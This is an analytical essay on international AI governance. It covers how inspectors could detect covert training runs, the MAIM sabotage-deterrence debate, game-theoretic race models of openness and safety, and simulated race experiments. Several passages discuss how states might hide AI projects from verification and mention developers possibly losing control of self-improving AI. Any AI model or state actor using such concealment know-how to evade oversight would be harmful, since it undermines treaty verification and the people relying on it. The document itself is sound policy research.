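*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) examines one hiding place in detail. Existing underwater data centres are small. Microsoft kept a sealed capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. The capsule used 240 kilowatts, and Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs two commercial capsules off Hainan with about 800 servers between them.

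The study examines whether a state could train a model underwater with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. The chips, networking and other equipment would draw 150 to 200 MW, more than 600 times as much as Microsoft's capsule. Undersea cables can carry that much power, and seawater makes cooling easier.

Repairs are the main problem with hiding a data center in a sealed capsule. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run with 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Technicians fix many of these faults by hand, for example by replugging a cable, which they can't do inside a sealed capsule. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but that would be very expensive and cause long delays.

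A rival would find it hard to detect the site once it was running. Ordinary satellite cameras and radar can't see that far underwater, and the waste heat would probably not show at the surface except in shallow, calm water. A listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres, usually inside the host's territorial waters, and the hum it picked up would be much like that of wind farms and ships' generators.

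Construction would be easier to spot. Building large capsules requires similar skills to building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and satellites can track those ships. Frequent repairs would bring ships back to the site, giving observers more chances to notice it. The study concludes that an underwater site is possible but a worse choice than one underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building. Its estimates are rough, but repairs would be the main obstacle even if the estimates were imprecise.

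### Research that needs few chips

Secret research is harder to find than a secret training run. Scher's June 2026 paper lists 28 ways to check whether a country is obeying limits on AI research. Eight of them, including whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants and sting operations, deal with covert projects. Most of the others require known laboratories or data centres to cooperate, for example by letting software review a company's code for forbidden work.

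Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, because a state could use them to run both experiments and AI systems that do the research. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough for intelligence agencies to watch the most important ones. Watching them will become less useful if AI takes over the research. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against covert projects, and both are available now.

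Inspectors may get a second chance to catch a secret project when it needs more chips than it has. If they review the code for every large training run on known chips, they may notice a method that nobody has published. This would not work if the state also had a large secret data centre.

### Proving a declaration without giving away secrets

A state that wants to show restraint can switch its chips off. Inspectors can check this with power meters and cameras, without seeing any code. A less drastic option is to limit how much data can pass between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still run models that answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together.

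It is harder to prove what working chips have done. In one proposed method, a developer records the data and settings for each training run and saves copies of the model's weights at regular intervals. An inspector picks a few stretches of the run, repeats them and checks that the resulting weights match the saved copies. If a tenth of the record were false and every false stretch would fail the test, repeating 20 random stretches would expose the fraud about 88% of the time.

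The developer won't want to show its rival the weights or the code, so the check would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trusted and that released only the result. Scher and Thiergart think building one could take one to six years. Each side would worry that chips supplied by the other contained hidden functions. Some chips already have security features that let a tester run a test on a model without seeing the model itself, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried these features with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could break the current versions.

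*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to stop a developer from later changing its account of the data that entered and left a data centre. Devices on every cable into and out of the centre would compute a hash of the data, a short code that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal them. An auditor could later ask for the original data, have a secure facility check them against the hash, and learn only whether the data complied with the rules.

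These methods have to be very precise. Suppose inspectors can account for 95% of the work done by 100,000 chips. The remaining 5% equals the work of 5,000 chips running full time, more than twice as many as DeepSeek said it used to train V3. Baker and colleagues warn that measuring chips from the outside, for example by their power use, leaves a significant margin of error. Hardware that could inspect all the traffic between chips would be more precise, but engineers would first have to redesign some of the equipment around the chips.

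Even perfect checks of declared data centres would not prove that a state had no others. Iraq had the same difficulty before 2003.

### How long could the secret last?

Recent cases suggest that a well-guarded project can stay out of the news for months. Engineers reportedly finished China's prototype EUV machine most of a year before Reuters wrote about it. Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their cryptography findings with the US government for several months before the public heard of them. Foreign intelligence agencies may have known about either project earlier. We know only about the secrets that came out, so secrets can probably last longer than these cases suggest.

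A single site with 100,000 or more H100s would be hard to keep secret even until it opened, because satellites can photograph it repeatedly during construction. But its owner could conceal what model it was training there until somebody talked or the model came into use. A few thousand chips could stay hidden for years if the staff were few and loyal and nobody traced the chips. A training method needs no building of its own, but rivals may discover it for themselves, as happened with the cryptography findings.

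Projects at any given level of capability will also get harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that the work chips do per watt grows 1.6-fold each year, and that better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train an equally good model by two-thirds each year. If both trends continued, a training run that now needs 130 MW would need 10 MW, the limit for satellite detection, in about 20 months. The most advanced projects might still be easy to see, because developers tend to use such gains to train larger models, but a state that only wanted to match today's best models could do so at a much smaller site.

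## Can deterrence work if rivals cannot see each other's AI projects?

Some strategists believe governments could deter each other from racing to build overwhelmingly powerful AI by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) named this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. MAIM requires each government to recognise a dangerous foreign project in time to stop it, and governments have misjudged much simpler things, such as the number of Soviet missiles.

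### A threat to sabotage

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone had superintelligence might build weapons that nobody else could match, perhaps including some that could disable a rival's nuclear forces. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Since either outcome would threaten a rival's survival, Hendrycks and colleagues expect the rival to sabotage the project rather than wait. A government that expects sabotage should have less reason to seek a monopoly.

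They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then grow until nobody could catch up.

The rival can escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as hacking that spoils a training run. It can then move to open cyberattacks, to physical attacks on data centres as a last resort, and finally to wider hostilities.

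Hendrycks and colleagues also propose ways to keep this from escalating. Governments would tell each other which projects would provoke which response. They would build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals check what the largest ones were being used for, eventually with AI inspectors. They would also choose not to harden their AI projects against sabotage, even though these are among their most valuable assets.

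MAIM is partly a forecast of what states will do and partly advice about what they should do. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the two, because states could start sabotaging each other without becoming safer.

### Acting before the rival succeeds

Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation, so a government doesn't need to know when its enemy will attack, only that it could still hit back. Under MAIM, a government might be unable to hit back once its rival has succeeded, so it has to act beforehand on an estimate of what the rival is about to achieve.

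Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and doubt that MAIM has any of them:

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear attack | No agreed point at which progress becomes intolerable |
| Timely warning | Incoming missiles are visible | Progress may be hidden or hard to judge |
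| Known attacker | Usually obvious | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Ability to respond survives | Very likely | Unknown |
| Response works | Very likely | Owners can rebuild data centres or move the work |
| Weapons stay under control | Very likely | Developers could lose control of advanced AI |
| Both sides understand the rules | Yes | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this is the wrong comparison because MAIM is pre-emption, so it doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike. They also say that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, though Iran, unlike China or the United States, has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

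The reply deals better with the need for surviving forces than with the need to identify the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect early sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line, which works only if the rival realises it was attacked and understands why. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, as DeepSeek's reportedly did in 2025, so a developer might mistake covert sabotage for an ordinary failure, or the reverse.

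### How weak evidence can justify an attack

A government considering sabotage can compare its cost with the expected loss from waiting. If an attack costs *c*, including any retaliation, and a rival's success would cost *V*, then an attack pays when the chance *p* that the rival has a decisive project satisfies

**p > c ÷ V**

Patell and Guest (2026) derive this rule in *Demonstrating Restraint* for the slightly different decision of whether to attack a rival that promises restraint but might turn aggressive later.

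Suppose an attack would do a government 15 units of harm and a rival's success would do it 100, so the threshold for attacking is a 15% chance that the rival has a decisive project. The government starts with an estimate of 5%. It then sees the rival stockpiling advanced chips, which could also be for a nationwide cloud service. Suppose 80% of states with a decisive project would stockpile chips, as would 20% of states with benign plans.

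Of 1,000 such rivals, 50 would have a decisive project, and 40 of those would stockpile. Of the 950 benign rivals, 190 would also stockpile. The chance that a stockpiling rival has a decisive project is therefore 40 in 230, or about 17%. That is above the threshold, so the government attacks, even though about five in six stockpiling rivals are benign.

The government has made no error in its arithmetic. It loses slightly less on average by attacking every rival that stockpiles than by never attacking at all. Suppose it could also inspect each stockpiling rival with a method that gives the right answer 90% of the time:

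| Policy | Attacks per 1,000 rivals | Benign rivals attacked | Decisive projects missed | Average loss to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never attack | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5.0 |
| Attack if the rival stockpiles chips | 230 | 190 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Attack only if it stockpiles and fails an inspection | 55 | 19 | 14 | 2.2 |

The inspection prevents 90% of the mistaken attacks and halves the government's average loss. A rival that passes has about a 2% chance of having a decisive project, and one that fails has about a 65% chance. Better observation therefore protects rivals that have no decisive project, but makes it easier to justify attacking those that do.

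The result also depends on how high the attack is on the escalation ladder. If the government would lose only 2 by launching a covert cyberattack, the threshold would be 2%, and it would attack at its starting estimate of 5%, before seeing any chips. If it would lose 60 by launching a missile strike that risked nuclear war, chip stockpiling would come nowhere near justifying the strike. These thresholds apply only if the attack is certain to work. With a 50% chance of success, the original threshold doubles to 30%, and the government holds back.

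### What each side would have to see

Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, gave four reasons why governments may not see enough of rivals' AI projects for MAIM to be safe. A government could detect a threat that isn't there and start a needless conflict, or miss a real one and let a rival win. Hendrycks, who edits AI Frontiers, and Khoja published their reply there a month later.

Arnold thinks MAIM relies too heavily on watching hardware, which can miss better training methods, as DeepSeek's rise showed. Hendrycks and Khoja would instead watch for an intelligence recursion, in which a fleet of AI systems engineers its successors without human involvement. This sign would be more relevant but harder to see from outside. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says the early stages of such a recursion have arguably begun,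 because AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. A government would need a spy or an inspector inside the company to tell heavy AI assistance from full automation.

The two also have no sharp boundary between them. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a developer advances in steps too small to provoke a response. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague limits can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that limit lies. The example shows that a limit can be vague, but a blackout caused by a cyberattack is much easier to notice than a change in how a laboratory does its research.

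If AI progress is fast, a breakthrough could come and go before a rival understood what was happening. Arnold describes a worse possibility, in which each government attacks first because it fears the other is about to. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks a recursion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could take only days or weeks. They respond that most projections put it at months to years, which they say leaves plenty of time to respond.

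Months may not be enough time to respond. After U-2 aircraft photographed Soviet bomber bases in 1956, American agencies took two years to sharply cut their bomber forecast. A government could respond much faster if it had prepared its sabotage in advance, but officials would still have to persuade its leaders that the threat was real. If Abecassis is right, MAIM would probably fail when it mattered most.

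**Dispersed development.** Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, many with several sites, and more laboratories in allied countries. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development needs data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily move them underground. This is a good answer for the largest training runs, but satellites can't reliably find smaller clusters that could still train important models. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests AI-assisted verification if development comes to need fewer chips, but Arnold objects that the tools don't exist yet.

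Arnold thinks China can currently monitor American AI projects more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones, because security at American laboratories is poor and Chinese counterintelligence faces fewer legal limits. Chinese open-weight models only partly offset this American disadvantage. The United States may therefore have to decide on weaker evidence than China does, which makes an American false alarm more likely.

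A failed spying mission on a rival's AI project can cause a crisis, and an agent placed to monitor the project could also steal its model. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology, so MAIM would not introduce the danger. One of the scheme's defenders, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggested that stealing a model could serve as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides. The thief may then feel safer, but the victim has a new reason to keep its next model secret.

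Hendrycks and Khoja also argue more generally that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that critics have blamed MAIM for problems it didn't create. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not make projects easier to see, but this doesn't show that MAIM helps. A government that has promised to sabotage threatening projects also has to prepare the means and decide when to use them. For MAIM to help, clearer warnings would have to prevent more mistakes than this readiness caused.

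### The reward for hiding

The threat of sabotage makes secrecy more valuable. Arnold expects a state to hide its progress and spread false information to look weaker than it is, because this could protect its projects from attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe a similar American strategy, in which Washington would promise massive retaliation for sabotage, harden its AI projects and make it difficult for China to judge where and when to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination.

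In the worked example, hiding can remove the benefit of an inspection. Suppose concealment is so good that the inspection catches only 20% of decisive projects instead of 90%, while still clearing 90% of benign ones. Of the 203 stockpiling rivals that pass, 32 (almost 16%) have a decisive project, so the government attacks a rival whether it passes or fails. A benign state gains nothing by admitting inspectors if they believe that a state with a decisive project could fool them.

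Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state which hardens its AI projects while refusing talks and transparency will confirm its rival's suspicions. Hardening also takes time and money that the state could have spent on research. Their argument seems right for a huge bunker, which satellites can photograph during construction. But a laboratory can keep quiet about its best results without giving such a warning or slowing its research much.

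Security also has innocent purposes, since companies need to protect their models from criminals and competitors. According to Delaney, someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should advise against the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into projects and sabotage them without missiles. But an opening left for Chinese intelligence might also let in others, and one aim of *Superintelligence Strategy* is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

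If developers protect their projects anyway, rivals lose the less severe options for deterring them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that deterrence would then depend only on the threat of missile attack, which they consider dangerously unstable.

### Would a government carry out the threat?

In 2025, three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, published an early critique of MAIM. Mazarr restates their critique in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about AI progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing what the three called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

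According to the RAND critique, the threat of sabotage also might not change anyone's behaviour. A state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is successfully sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats could at least steer a determined state away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on protection.

The RAND objection is strongest if MAIM requires a state to give up advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to deter a recursion, and a state could avoid one while continuing to sell and improve other AI. Complying would then harm the state less than losing its whole programme. But a narrower demand is harder for a rival to check.

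The threat of retaliation is another problem for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of American threat as evidence that vague red lines work. If such threats deter destructive cyberattacks, they should also discourage China from attacking an American AI project in the way MAIM requires.

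Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. Such reluctance and disbelief make a mistaken attack less likely, but they also weaken the deterrent. Leaders might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis, if they could plainly see that a rival's AI was improving itself rapidly.

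Other research raises doubts about who would attack. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* developed a framework for judging when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least matches humans at most cognitive tasks, might lead to preventive war. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that the probability of such a war is low. It considers an attack relatively more likely from a state trying to preserve its own AGI monopoly than from one trying to prevent a rival's, which is the case MAIM concentrates on.

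Game theory supports MAIM's prediction of sabotage more than its claim that sabotage will keep rivals stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as countries that would both grow fastest if they cooperated. But each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Adding the option of pre-emptive strikes makes the model less stable, although shared dangers such as losing control of AI can create conditions for cooperation. These results depend on the payoffs the author chose, so the model shows how sabotage could become normal but not how likely that is.

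### Resilience and reassurance

Several RAND researchers prefer to make AI projects harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes strengthening the American AI industry against attack and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow AI progress. Mazarr also proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. He says MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation.

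Mazarr's approach does not rely on a threat of sabotage because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, with no single moment at which one country gains absolute power. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI, would turn a short lead into a huge one. Resilience looks safer than MAIM if progress stays gradual, but if progress suddenly accelerates, a country may regret having made its rival's projects impossible to stop.

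Mazarr's plan would also make observation harder. It includes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry while gathering as much intelligence as possible about China's. If Beijing did the same, both governments would be concealing more of their own work while trying to learn more about the other's. Hendrycks and Khoja would interpret some of these measures as preparations for a bid for dominance.

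Patell and Guest look for ways to make a leading state less frightening to its rivals. A rival deciding whether to attack may doubt that decisive AI is possible, that the United States will get it first, or that Washington would use it to destroy other governments. Reassurance only has to keep the combined probability of all three below the level at which the rival would attack. In the worked example, if the government thinks it 80% likely rather than certain that a successful rival would use its advantage against it, the danger falls from 17% to about 14%, and the government no longer attacks.

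A promise may not produce even this modest change. In Patell and Guest's basic model, a public promise keeps the peace only if the stronger state would lose at least as much by breaking it as it could gain from domination. Spending money in advance to show good faith doesn't distinguish a sincere state from an aggressive one in the model, because an aggressive state would also pay to avoid an attack. Even if a government is sincere, its later leaders may not keep the promise.

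### How much of the scheme survives

The strength of these criticisms depends on how severe the attack is. Governments can already carry out covert sabotage, and they need little certainty to do so because it risks little. MAIM is plausible as a forecast that such sabotage will happen, but the attacks may also hit many benign projects, and the victims may not know what they are supposed to stop doing. A missile strike would be unmistakable, but a government would need far better evidence to risk one against a nuclear power.

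Weak proxies, dispersed laboratories and escalating espionage would lead to more mistakes under MAIM but would not defeat it, and inspections could reduce those mistakes. Very fast progress would defeat it, since even an honest warning would come too late. Effective concealment would also defeat it, because governments would either miss the projects they wanted to deter or attack projects that were benign but whose developers could not prove it. The threat of sabotage encourages this concealment, so MAIM would need working inspections before it could be a stable form of deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to push states towards inspections, but states may first respond by hiding their projects better.

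Delaney quantifies the forecast, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that MAIM would slow AI development. The three estimates are his own judgments, and raising or lowering them all by ten percentage points changes the result to 39% or 15%. Delaney considers separately whether such an arrangement would last for years without a secret attempt to break out, which he thinks depends mainly on verification.

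## Would more openness about capabilities make an AI race safer?

Inspections could prevent some mistaken attacks under MAIM, but a government that learns more about its rival may also take more risks with its own AI. If it finds that they are level, it may skip safety work to get ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modelled this choice in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) and found that openness can raise or lower the danger, depending on how much a small lead matters.

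### A race between two states

In the model, two states compete to build a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for everyone. Each gets a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a state down, so its performance in the race equals its capability minus its safety level. The winner uses the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.9 has a 10% chance of causing a disaster.

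A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus *enmity* if its rival wins safely. Enmity ranges from 0, where a state doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

*Decisiveness* measures how far a small lead settles the race:

**chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−decisiveness × performance lead))**

At a decisiveness of 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning, regardless of performance. At a decisiveness of 5, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives over 99%.

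Suppose two equally capable states have enmity of 0.9 and both start with full safety, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.55. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, it gains a lead of 0.1. At a decisiveness of 5, its expected payoff rises to about 0.60, so the cut is worth making. At a decisiveness of 1, the cut raises its chance of winning to only 52%, and its expected payoff falls to 0.52.

The rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until neither gains by going further. With enmity of 0.9 and each state aware of the other's capability, the model's equations give these chances of disaster:

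| Decisiveness | Equal capability | Capability gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 10% |
| 10 | 78% | 9% |

When one side is far ahead, it can keep full or almost full safety and still expect to win. The other side cuts corners on safety, but this rarely matters because it rarely wins. When the two sides are level, the danger depends almost entirely on decisiveness.

### Unknown, private and public capabilities

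Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases: states know nobody's capability, not even their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's. The second case, private information, is closest to a race between secretive governments.

With private information, a weak state assumes that it is probably behind and cuts safety, even if its rival is just as weak or so far ahead that cutting is pointless. Public information corrects such mistakes, but closely matched states also learn from it that a small cut could win the race. Openness makes the race safer at low and moderate decisiveness, where the first effect is stronger, but more dangerous at high decisiveness, where the second is. In the paper's main example, with enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public information becomes more dangerous than private information at a decisiveness of about 6.

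An AI race is never riskier when states know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, than when each state knows only its own, because a state that doesn't know its own capabilities can't know that it is weak. This has little practical use, since a government usually knows something about its own projects.

An earlier model, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, was more pessimistic about openness. It has much the same set-up, but the team with the best performance always wins, which amounts to infinite decisiveness. For two teams, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

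| | Nobody's capability known | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capability up to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capability up to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information increases the danger, though in their model public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the race and found that openness was then the safer choice in many more cases.

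Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War history. During the missile gap, the United States wrongly believed it was behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, and it built more than 1,000 of them by 1965. If the Soviet Union had credibly revealed how few it had, the two sides might both have built fewer. Sputnik illustrates the opposite danger, because the launch showed the United States that a close rival had got ahead, and President Eisenhower sped up the American satellite programme. But the launch also helped create the false belief in a missile gap, so the two cases are hard to separate. They also can't test the model, because they were chosen to illustrate it.

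### How decisive is the AI race?

Decisiveness tends to be low when researchers don't know what will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and the United States spent heavily to build one first.

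Small leads in AI have decided little so far. Chinese developers have repeatedly matched American models within months, partly because methods spread and models can be trained on each other's outputs. This favours openness, but a lead of a few months could become decisive if AI systems began to develop their own successors. Openness would then become dangerous in the last stage of the race, when governments would most want to know how they compared with their rivals. A government could stop sharing new information at that point, but its rival would already know roughly how close the two were.

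The model also includes only one danger, an accident with the new technology. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives makes miscalculation more likely. In the model, by contrast, uncertainty about the technology makes states more careful. Both could be right, since the same uncertainty might discourage governments from cutting corners in the laboratory but also lead them to misjudge each other in a crisis.

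### Where the model fits AI badly

**Capability is fixed.** Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that a race is too short for a state to increase its capability much. But AI developers can increase theirs by buying chips, copying methods or stealing models, and openness may help them. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which the laggard can catch up. In that model, when the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Disclosure that helps it catch up could therefore increase the danger.

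*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a related dilemma for an American superintelligence project. If foreign spies can infiltrate it, rivals may keep pace, and if they can't, rivals may attack.

When capabilities change over time, secrecy also makes it easier to cheat on a slowdown. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention. In its model, safety research advances steadily, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. The firms slow down out of self-interest if the danger is great enough and race if it is small. In between, either outcome is possible.

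Slowing down together is harder if firms can hide new models until they release them. Suppose safety research moves at half the speed of the fastest possible AI development, and two firms have agreed to develop AI only as fast as safety research moves. A firm that secretly goes at full speed for six months gets ahead by three months of full-speed work before its rival sees anything. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, openness about unreleased models would help even when the two sides are close in the race, as long as they were trying to slow down.

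**Information in the model is either correct or absent.** The model's assumptions fix what each state knows. Real governments choose what to reveal, and under the model's incentives they would have reasons to mislead. A state that is slightly ahead would want its rival to believe that catching up is impossible. Openness would therefore need checks that a rival could trust. The model also leaves out the actual situation, in which governments have only a rough idea of each other's capability and could both believe they were narrowly behind.

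A two-player model leaves out the effect of additional teams. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60% when enmity is 1, capability is at most 2 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. More teams also make the race more dangerous when all capabilities are public. When each team knows only its own capability, more teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and the best of many teams is less likely to be weak. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Openness between Washington and Beijing would not remove this competition among companies.

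Both race models also assume at first that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety matter too, the danger rose in all three information cases. This version probably fits AI better, because a developer in second place can still release a dangerous system. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

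### What people do in simulated races

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a safe move took a player forward one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more but raised the chance that a winner would lose all its earnings. Players could see each other's moves and progress.

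Players tended to respond to unsafe moves with unsafe moves of their own. When a player was level with the opponent and had just chosen the safe move, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose one next. Players who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead. This suggests that openness can spread recklessness between rivals. However, the researchers found these patterns after the effects they had planned to test failed to appear. No version of the game hid the rival's progress, so the experiment can't show that secrecy would have been safer. Players also risked only their own money, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

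*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the next decade or so of AI. Teams play governments and technology companies. Each turn, they assign researchers to projects and take up to two policy actions, and they can keep either secret. A facilitator decides what happens, and a dice roll usually determines whether the most advanced AI is safe.

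Secrecy caused trouble in many sessions. Players spied on each other widely, and most used underhand tactics in private while condemning such tactics in public. One example action is for a company to sign a treaty limiting research and then secretly break it. But even when all research was public, technology companies almost always tried to advance as fast as they could. Players got the best results when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several years and agreed on treaties with strong verification.

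These findings are more useful for generating ideas than for testing them. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided how players' actions turned out and then wrote about it. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Many players already worked on AI or were training to, and no group played under different secrecy rules for comparison.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on a more controlled set of games from early 2023, in which people with at least ten years of national security experience handled a crisis with a rival great power. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about the rival's use of AI, but this had no observable effect on their strategy. But a crisis lasts days or weeks, so the result is weak evidence about a race in which players choose how much to invest in safety.

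### Showing strength and showing restraint

A rival that knows what a state's AI can do will still want to know how the state would use it. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other nuclear powers that it would not use overwhelmingly powerful AI to destroy their governments. The United States can prove a capability by demonstrating it, but a promise of restraint would have to hold after it became far more powerful. A penalty for breaking that promise might seem trivial once nobody could resist the United States, even if it looks severe today.

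Spending in instalments won't persuade a rival any more than spending in advance, because an aggressive government would spend the money too. Public promises are slightly better, because breaking one damages a government's reputation. But American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to. In Patell and Guest's formal model, a promise can distinguish a restrained government from an aggressive one only in the unusual case where breaking it would be very damaging and the aggressive government would rather fight an early war than have an advantage it couldn't use.

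A more promising option is for the United States to put up a deposit that it would lose by attacking. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its commitment, that country could seize or destroy them. The deposit would have to be worth more than the gains from domination, and the host would have to act before American forces could take the chips back. No government has tried anything like this, and the United States would be very unlikely to agree to it today.

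The strongest assurance would be to make an attack impossible, for example with AI systems that reliably refused to help with one. Developers don't yet know how to guarantee such refusals. A rival would also need proof that the known systems had these limits and that the United States had no secret systems, which brings back the problem of finding hidden projects.

Some measures meant to reassure would also reveal capabilities. The Pentagon could give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI, but announcing this might suggest that such weapons were on the way.

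Showing strength can also undo reassurance. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that decisive AI is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival. The combined risk is 12.5%, below the 15% threshold for attack in the earlier MAIM example. If an American demonstration raises the first two figures to 90%, the combined risk rises to about 40%. To bring it back below 15%, the United States would have to persuade the rival that the chance of it using the AI to destroy them was less than 19%.
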